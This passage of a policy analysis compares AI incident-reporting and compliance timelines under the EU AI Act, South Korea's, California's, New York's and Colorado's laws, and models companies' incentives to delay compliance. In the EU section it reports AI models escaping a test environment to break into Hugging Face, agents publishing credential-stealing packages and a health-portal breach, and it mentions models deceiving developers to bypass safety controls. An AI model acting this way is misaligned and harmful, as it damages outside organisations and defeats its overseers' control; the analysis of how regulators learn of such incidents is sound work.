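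Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act works without logs or duties for users, so reporting a visible event does not need all five. Monitoring does need all five when the harm appears only in patterns, as discrimination does. A single rejection cannot prove that the recruitment program is biased, and without records nobody can compare a thousand rejections.

The law has to define what counts as an incident, which systems are covered, and whether that includes systems already on sale. The AI Act has settled only what counts as an incident. In a working document on the Commission's proposal, the Council of the European Union also treats no system as high-risk until Article 6 applies. For monitoring to work in the interval, the legislators would have had to keep Article 6 on its original date and exclude monitoring and reporting from the exemption for existing systems.

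Logs are the most expensive item, because some companies would have to rebuild their software to produce them. Legislators could limit the early duty to keeping the logs a system already generates. This would leave gaps, but it would cost little and prevent companies from deleting evidence that an investigator might need in 2028.

The AI Act provides for national authorities to receive reports, although many governments set theirs up late. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office. The legislators could have had the AI Office temporarily accept reports for countries without a national authority.

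Penalties for failing to report matter because reporting a fault can cost a company money. According to Latham & Watkins, reports often lead to measures such as recalls or sales bans, which an authority can order within seven days. Suppose a software company with an annual turnover of €10 million would lose €500,000 by withdrawing its recruitment program. If it reports a fault, it loses that sum for certain. If it stays silent, the authority has a one-in-five chance of finding out anyway, and the company would then lose the €500,000 and pay a fine. On these figures alone, silence is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds €2 million.

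The AI Act's fines could not reach that level for such a company, even if legislators added Article 73 to the list in Article 99(4). Article 99 caps the fine for a small or medium-sized company at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, which here means €300,000. When setting a fine, authorities may consider whether the company reported its own breach, but this makes little difference if the maximum is already too low.

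The deployer's duties could close the gap. The postponed Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the authority as well as the provider. If that raised the chance of discovery from one in five to two in three, a fine of just over €250,000, which is below the €300,000 maximum, would make reporting the cheaper choice.

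## Do other AI laws put their duties in a different order?

Several AI laws order their duties differently. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and South Korea's AI Basic Act imposed duties on companies first and delayed the fines. California and New York require developers of the largest models to assess their own products, publish the results and report accidents, but no authority approves a model before release. Colorado postponed its whole law before it took effect, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, then replaced it with a lighter one.

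| Law | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) | 2 August 2026 | Formal questions to companies, no known fine |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Grace period |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Applies, with proposals to strengthen it |
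| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet started |
| Colorado, 2024 law | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Same dates | Repealed before it started |
| Colorado, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | After the attorney general makes rules | Not yet started |

### The EU's year without fines

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Since 2 August 2025, a company that releases such a model has had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

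Developers of the most advanced models have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

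Companies can show that they comply with these duties by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice, with no notified body or CE marking involved. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. A company that follows the Code's safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, evaluates the model, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. It can release the model without waiting for a reply. After release, it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15.

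The Code shows companies what is likely to satisfy the regulator for these models, roughly as harmonised standards should for high-risk systems. The experts finished it in about ten months, whereas CEN and CENELEC have been working on the high-risk standards since 2023. The Code is looser than a standard and gives no presumption of conformity. That is probably easier to accept when one office can question each of the few dozen developers it supervises than when national authorities supervise thousands of software sellers.

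In the first year, the AI Office could ask for information but could not punish a refusal. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, recalls the supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major companies were slow to disclose their training data and that the disclosures remained vague. The Commission also waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

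In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office. However, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

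All three incidents happened while the duty applied but the fines did not. Companies may report selectively when nobody can fine them, but the wording of the Act offers another explanation. The legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Only one part of the definition, serious harm to property, could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. If "property" means physical objects, as the institute thinks it probably does, a break-in that only compromises data falls outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

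It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released by OpenAI on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute considers Sol the more natural basis for the duty. If only the internal model had been involved, a company might have argued that it had no duty to the AI Office.

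The year without fines exposed these gaps before any company faced a penalty because of them. The AI Office still lacked full information, because it knew only the details of the July incident that OpenAI chose to share.

The EU AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a company just for failing to answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request the source code. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office and has opened a whistleblower channel.

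The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt as the institute about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. There is no public report of a fine so far.

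The August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 is stricter than the open-ended exemption for most older high-risk systems. It may make little difference, because developers replace their models quickly and few of the most advanced ones from before August 2025 are likely to be in wide use by then.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its publication. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose fines until at least January 2027.

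The Korean Act's duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare, took effect at the same time as its other duties. A company must judge beforehand whether its system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must manage the risks, keep documentation and arrange human oversight. The Act encourages companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance but does not require it.

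South Korea's approach is close to Austria's proposal for the EU's high-risk rules, under which duties would bind from the original date and fines would start later. It also shows that legislators can start such duties before they have a full set of technical standards, provided that early mistakes cost companies little. In South Korea, they would cost little even without the delay in fines, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large company.

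During the grace period the ministry planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations, and to help companies with their questions. It will therefore learn which duties companies find unclear, but much less about how well they comply.

### California: publish first, report later

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

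The developer must first write and publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

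Under SB 53, the state does not tell developers what a good assessment looks like. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers need only describe whether and how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Missing standards, the EU's main reason for postponing its high-risk rules, therefore could not delay SB 53. Each developer sets its own baseline, and the attorney general can sue it for departing from that baseline. The weakness is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

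SB 53 also applies to models before they go on sale. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The EU Act covers this stage much less clearly.

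Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours when someone could soon die or be badly hurt. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. McGuireWoods (2025) summarizes the law section by section.

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims and gathers evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma this approach is meant to avoid. Legislators who act early may fix bad rules in place, while those who wait may leave people unprotected.

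So far the public has seen only part of that information. Developers publish their frameworks and release reports, but people cannot obtain incident reports through public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. There is no public sign yet that the attorney general has sought a penalty.

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, three of the law's four categories of incident require physical harm to have occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely be sure of.

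Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the report can be brief. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The law does not authorize Cal OES to order an investigation or a follow-up report. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that a developer can limit what the state learns about internal use by assessing the risks less thoroughly.

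The institute recommends requiring reports of observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or attacking another computer system on its own, whether or not they cause harm. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to propose amendments, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill intended to slow down AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

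California's legislators thus found a serious gap in SB 53 during its first year, which is what an early start should achieve. But they learned of it because OpenAI announced the incident, not through the reporting system they had set up.

### New York: a regulator that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies from 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to report anything under it yet. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

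New York's amended law closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. As in California, nobody has to approve a model before its release.

New York differs in two ways that affect the order of duties. First, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026). The Machine Herald is an automated news site, but Hochul announced the same limit when she signed the original bill. Second, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, enforces the law and has broad authority to make rules under it. If a new kind of incident falls outside the law's definitions, the department may be able to respond faster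 than California, where the legislature would have to amend SB 53.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and releases the model on 1 March 2027 in Europe, California and New York. On 10 May it learns that an agent running on the model has broken into another company's servers.

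| Stage | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release on 1 March | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, send a report to the AI Office | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Publish risk documents, file disclosures |
| Official approval | None | None | None |
| Break-in, nobody hurt | Report by 15 May if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably no report | Probably no report |
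| Break-in disables a medical device and a patient dies | Report by 20 May | Report by 25 May, or within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | Report by 13 May |

The entries for New York assume that its definition of an incident is as narrow as California's, which seems likely but depends on the rules the department makes. In all three places, the first account a regulator receives comes from the developer. Only the EU has a power designed to let the regulator run its own tests on the model, and the AI Office has held that power for just four months.

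### Colorado: a law that never started

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It was closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to SB 53 because it covered systems that affect decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and education. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of their systems, and companies had to notify the attorney general of any discrimination they discovered, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The assessment and reporting duties would both have started on 1 February 2026.

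Governor Jared Polis called for changes almost as soon as he signed the law. The legislature failed to agree on a reform and in August 2025 passed a short amendment that moved the start to 30 June 2026 (Government Technology reported the signing). Like the EU's, this was a stop-the-clock amendment, but it delayed the law by only five months.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice asked to join the case. In response, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law until he completed detailed rules or the legislature amended it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The June date had therefore lost most of its practical effect before the legislature acted.

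The legislature then replaced the law. The new act, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) quotes its main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, as saying that "everybody lost and everybody won". Polis signed the act on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. Polis had wanted a narrower law from the beginning, so the lawsuit probably did more to speed up the change than to cause it.

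Colorado's legislators dropped the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. They kept duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An employer in Denver that ranks job applicants with a program may now have to disclose this and keep records, but it does not have to assess the program every year. The records are useful if someone later investigates a complaint, but they do not reveal discrimination unless somebody looks at them.

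Colorado's regulators have learned nothing about AI systems from two and a half years of delay, because no company ever had to assess a system or report a problem. From lobbying, failed bills and a lawsuit, legislators learned which duties companies resisted, but not which systems harmed people.

Even the January date is not entirely firm. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027 that define, among other things, when a system "materially influences" a decision. Shortly after the new law passed, LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court stay was delaying them, but it still advised companies to prepare for January.

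### Has the federal government displaced any state date?

No federal law has yet overridden a date set by a state AI law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress can override one, and only a court can strike one down.

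In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, reports Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applies, and the New York and Colorado laws are due to start on 1 January.

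Federal pressure helped undo Colorado's June 2026 date, since the Justice Department supported the lawsuit that led the attorney general to hold off. Such pressure does not always work, as California shows. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that several states are converging on similar laws based on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI.

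A federal override would remove duties in New York and Colorado that nobody has started to perform, but in California it would interrupt reports that developers already send. Cal OES would then lose its source of information just as it was due to publish the first summary.

### Large models and high-risk systems compared

Developers of the largest models already have duties before and after release in both the EU and California. They test a model, largely by methods they choose, and describe the results to the public or a regulator. They don't need permission to release the model, but they must report serious incidents. Regulators can then tighten the requirements as they learn more.

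Sellers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to complete an assessment before they can sell, but that duty has not begun, and it is unclear whether they must already report harm. The more demanding duties therefore start later.

This has an odd result when the two kinds of product are combined. Suppose the recruitment program that ranks applicants over 50 too low runs on one of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the software company bought from another developer. In May 2027 it is disputed whether the software company must report the discrimination under Article 73. The model's developer clearly has a reporting duty, which can cover breaches of fundamental rights that its model contributed to indirectly. But the developer has no contact with the supermarket or its applicants, so it is the company least likely to find out about the discrimination.

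## Does postponement change what companies invest?

Postponement gives companies that sell high-risk AI systems a financial reason to delay spending on compliance, and gives some of them a reason not to spend at all. It matters much less to the laboratories that develop general-purpose models, because legislators did not postpone the main duties for those models. In the electricity industry, companies have invested less where legislators had a record of reversing rules. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for AI.

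### Why it can pay to wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a company cannot recover the money it spends on a project, faces an uncertain future, and is able to wait, the chance to learn more before paying has a value, which economists call option value. A company that invests today gives up that value, so the project must be profitable enough to make up for the loss.

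Companies often have reason to delay spending on AI Act compliance. They cannot resell a technical file, legislators may still change the duties, and the postponement gives companies time to find out whether they will. But a cleaner data set improves a product whether or not the law requires it, so the case for waiting is strongest for work that serves only to satisfy the Act.

In an illustrative example, a company is developing a credit-scoring program to launch in January 2028. It can do the compliance work in August 2026 for €30,000, or wait 16 months and pay €37,500, because the rush before the deadline raises the price by 25 per cent. If the company can earn 8 per cent a year on its money in the meantime, the later bill is equivalent to about €33,800 in August 2026. Doing the work in August 2026 is therefore cheaper if the duty is certain to apply.

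Repeal changes the answer, because a company that has waited then pays nothing. Let C be the cost now, g the extra cost of rushing, r the yearly return, T the waiting time in years and p the chance of repeal. Waiting costs on average

(1 − p) × C(1 + g) / (1 + r)^T

and is cheaper than acting now if

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / (1 + g)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.11, so the company saves money on average by waiting if it thinks the chance of repeal is greater than 11 per cent. This threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions, as the table shows.

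| Assumption changed | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting if the duty is certain | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of repeal is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30,000 | €33,800 | 11% |
| Rushing costs nothing extra | €30,000 | €27,100 | Always cheaper |
| New standards make the later work a quarter cheaper | €30,000 | €25,400 | Always cheaper |
| Early work has an even chance of needing €6,000 of corrections later | €32,700 | €33,800 | 4% |
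| Acting now wins a contract that brings €4,000 in profit | €26,000 | €33,800 | 23% |

Legislators are more likely to reduce a duty than to abolish it, and a smaller change gives a company less reason to wait. If the company expects legislators either to halve the work required or to leave it unchanged, it should wait only if it thinks the chance of halving is above 23 per cent.

The AI Omnibus makes it likely that duties for AI in regulated products will be reduced. The European Union's final text requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's duties because the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. A lift manufacturer that waits for that decision will still have a year before its duties begin. Annex III systems have no equivalent arrangement, but the Commission must produce a simplified documentation form for smaller companies.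 It is also reviewing all its digital rules for further changes to propose. Postponed duties can disappear altogether, as they did when Colorado repealed its 2024 law.

The exemption for existing systems gives companies more reason to wait before investing in compliance. A company that sells its program before the cut-off can be sure the obligations won't apply to that program until its design changes significantly.

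### Where the cost estimates come from

The €30,000 in the example is close to a figure in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS carried out in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They estimated that meeting five proposed requirements, from data quality to human oversight, would cost €29,277 a year for an AI system worth €170,000, or 17 per cent of its value.

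The figure comes from a list of the tasks an average company would face. The company would need 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, a fifth of a full-time specialist's post, €5,000 of security testing and €500 of extra data. Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI.

The study gives this as a yearly cost, but the example treats it as a single payment. If a company spends €29,277 every year, a 16-month postponement saves it about €39,000, whatever happens to the law afterwards.

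The estimate leaves out the quality management system that the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. Setting up the quality management system and taking one product through an outside assessment would cost a 100-person company between €193,000 and €330,050, and maintaining compliance would cost another €71,400 a year. These figures come largely from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, although six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic.

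The study assumed that an outside body would audit the company, but under the final Act, most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. Without the fees for audits and outside review, the initial cost falls to between about €125,000 and €225,000. A company that already has a quality management system would pay far less.

These figures were publicly disputed in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, wrote that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk, and the 17 per cent describes a company that does none of the required work already. The Center's analyst replied that his figure included a quality management system.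 According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left this out because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

Both sides' figures are still cited. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* argues that a 50-person company making AI for a regulated product faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The Commission's researchers put the first-year cost for a company of that size at €216,000 to €319,000, including upkeep. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That range is not in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which gives only totals of €100 million to €500 million in compliance costs by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, plus another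 2 to 5 per cent for verification.

A higher cost increases the amount a company gains or loses by waiting, but the 11 per cent threshold stays the same because C cancels out of the condition for waiting. If the chance of repeal is one in four, waiting saves the credit-scoring company about €4,600 on average. A company facing a bill of €225,000 would save about €34,600.

A high cost can also keep a company out of the market. Some companies interviewed for the study said they might avoid regulated AI altogether, and a postponement could bring them back for a while. The study did not estimate how much a company loses when waiting for a certificate delays its launch.

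### What happened in renewable energy

The best evidence on how companies respond to unreliable rules comes from electricity. From the late 1990s, many American states required power suppliers to obtain a minimum share of their electricity from renewables. The policies were similar, but companies built far more wind and solar capacity in some states than in others. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) asked whether the states' legislative records explained part of the difference.

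Fabrizio used the repeal of electricity restructuring laws as a measure of instability separate from the renewables policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity markets, and eight later repealed them. Investors could reasonably have expected those eight to be more likely to reverse policy again. *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), a presentation of the work in progress, describes data on 1,029 combinations of state and year from 1990 to 2010.

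In states that had not repealed a restructuring law, average new renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts a year, from 28 before the renewables policy to 204 afterwards. In states that had repealed one, it rose by 63, from 45 to 108. The difference between the two groups remained significant after controlling for electricity prices, population, existing capacity and the politics of each state's legislature.

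Another result supports her interpretation. A state's renewables target creates demand for plants in that state and sometimes in neighbouring ones. Companies in the eight states were less willing to build plants to meet their own state's target, but no less willing to build for the rest of the region. If these states had simply been poor places for wind farms, companies should have been less willing to build for either purpose.

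She acknowledges that only eight states had repealed a law, and she asks whether results from electricity apply to other industries. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a wind farm earns money from the policy while a compliance programme mostly costs money. Both kinds of spending are hard to recover and lose much of their value if the rule disappears, and her argument depends on this. However, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules once and has not repealed them, so European companies have less reason for doubt than investors had in those eight states.

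Holburn (2012) compared two places with different levels of regulatory risk. Texas set a target of 5,880 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2015 and had far exceeded it by 2010. Ontario set a target of 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and reached barely half. Holburn considers regulatory risk one of several causes of Ontario's shortfall, but comparing two places cannot show how much it contributed.

Uncertainty can also speed up investment. Some governments guarantee renewable producers a price for their electricity, known as a feed-in tariff. In the mathematical model of *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, companies invest sooner when a cut in the tariff becomes more likely. The two results are compatible if companies hurry to secure a benefit they might lose but wait when they might escape a burden. The AI Omnibus gives the seller of a recruitment program both motives,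 since an early sale can secure the exemption and compliance work can wait. Investment in products could therefore rise while investment in compliance falls.

### What companies had done before the delay

Many companies had done little to prepare for the AI Act before anyone proposed a delay. Deloitte's German legal arm surveyed 500 people responsible for AI decisions in September 2024, and 53.8 per cent said their organisation had taken no measures, according to the news site Forkast. The Annex III rules were then due to start in August 2026.

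The European Commission asked signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, about their difficulties and costs. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports 44 responses, almost half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Even among these companies that had volunteered to start early, three-quarters cited ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and just over half cited late standards.

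The Commission used the same survey to estimate how much the postponement would save. A fifth of respondents expected missing standards to raise their costs by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected an increase of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The rest could not give a figure. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34 per cent from these answers and used it to estimate a saving of €68 million to €204 million a year for all companies.

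The 34 per cent average depends heavily on its assumptions. It comes from taking the middle of each range, counting "more than 80" as 80, and treating the 40 per cent who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57 per cent. The reported percentages are also possible only if the question got 15 or 30 answers. The answers do support the basic point that companies expect to pay more when they have to work without standards, which in the credit-scoring example is enough to make waiting cheaper.

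Two surveys from 2026 again found little progress. Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm, reported in April that 78 per cent of organisations had not taken meaningful steps towards compliance. The firm sells compliance services and assessed its own clients, so the figure may not hold for companies in general. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a study of how software teams turn the Act into technical requirements, had 15 respondents. Six organisations were trying out measures or adapting their processes, four were following developments and one had fully implemented its internal requirements. Seven respondents spent less than ten hours a month on compliance with laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR.

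These surveys are not evidence of a decline from 2024 to 2026, because their questions and respondents differed. Nobody has published a survey of the same companies' spending before and after the postponement. Spending was low to begin with, which limits how much the postponement can have reduced it. A company that had spent nothing by late 2025 had nothing to cut, though it may have dropped plans to start.

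### How companies reacted

The most direct report of a slowdown is *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, which the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) wrote for the regulatory news service MLex in January. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's proposed delay was slowing companies' compliance investments, leading them to redirect resources, and unsettling the new profession of AI governance specialists. August 2026 was still the legal deadline at that point, so companies apparently began to adjust once the delay looked likely, as the theory predicts. Bertuzzi does not put a figure on the slowdown.

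EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on behalf of European AI companies, had also requested a postponement of at least 12 to 24 months in October 2025. Banks welcomed the delay too, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), although those that use chatbots still had to meet the transparency rules in August. Neither the request nor the banks' reaction shows whether companies meant to spend the extra months on better preparation or on something else.

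In the Commission's consultations, consumer associations, some standards bodies and members of the public warned against slowing down, because companies might lose the incentive to invest in compliance. The Commission recorded the warning in its working document but did not estimate this effect when it calculated the savings.

Interest in the Act continued. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools that help companies work out which duties they have. One of them had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, when negotiators reached their provisional deal on the delay. Some visitors may only have wanted to know the new dates. The tools are also a poor substitute for compliance work. Tao and colleagues found that they tend to omit or oversimplify important duties, and warn that companies relying on them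 may wrongly believe they comply.

### The cost to companies that prepared early

The AI Omnibus became law six days before the original deadline. A company that could not risk breaking the law therefore had to keep preparing through the spring of 2026, while a less cautious competitor could save money by betting on the delay.

The cautious company loses money in several ways. If it paid €30,000 in August 2026 for work it could have done in December 2027, paying early costs it about €3,200 at 8 per cent a year. It may also have to redo work if the final standards differ from its interpretation of the rules. A "small mid-cap", a company slightly too large to count as medium-sized, can now use the simplified documentation, which the Commission estimates will save about €2,000 per system. One that had already written the full version has lost that saving. Companies that also launched early lose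 the most. A provider that sold a fully compliant recruitment program in July 2026 has paid to meet requirements that may never apply to its exempt competitors.

Early preparation still has value if it brings in business or prevents harm. Experts told Bertuzzi that early movers gain advantages and that companies may be better off preparing anyway. Mills describes business customers who consider compliance when choosing suppliers and write warranties about the AI Act into their contracts. A supplier that already has its documents and test results can sign such a contract sooner. In the credit-scoring example, waiting becomes cheaper than preparing once the chance of repeal reaches 11 per cent. If early preparation brings in a single contract with €4,000 in profit, that threshold rises to 23 per cent.

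### Reasons to keep spending

Customers can give companies a reason to prepare before the law requires it, even outside the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examined organisations in four African countries. Some are directly subject to the Act. Others face pressure from contracts, procurement requirements and audit clauses, or from European buyers who expect evidence of good AI governance before doing business. A change to the dates in Article 113 does not alter a contract that a supplier has already signed, but customers may become less demanding if they no longer face a deadline of their own.

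Other laws also give companies reasons for some of this spending. A bank needs to understand its credit-scoring program to answer questions under the GDPR, and an employer needs evidence to defend itself under equality law. Under the AI Omnibus, authorities will treat a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the system and it meets that act's conditions. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III rules. Security spending therefore helps companies comply with both laws and is less exposed to a change in either one. No comparable law requires providers to test a recruitment program for accuracy or design it for human oversight, so that work depends more on the AI Act's date.

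More time can also improve the quality of compliance work. A company that rushes to meet a deadline without standards to follow may produce a long file that demonstrates little. With another 16 months, it can collect better test data, train its staff and correct faults before launch. *From Obligation to Specification* found that most of the companies it studied still handled compliance by hand and reported several obstacles in their data, problems that take time to fix. The work improves only if the company continues it during the delay, because a company that stops until mid-2027 will face the same rush then.

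### The laboratories

The economics of waiting hardly matter for the main EU duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, because those duties already apply and the AI Omnibus did not postpone them. A laboratory that put off testing its newest model would be breaking the law.

The postponement also affects laboratories that sell high-risk systems of their own, such as a recruitment service built on their model. They have the same reason to wait as any other provider. Laboratories also supply models to companies that build high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the company will get, but legislators postponed that article with the other high-risk duties. A laboratory may therefore spend less for now on answering these companies' compliance questions, although it must still give them basic documentation under the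 rules for models.

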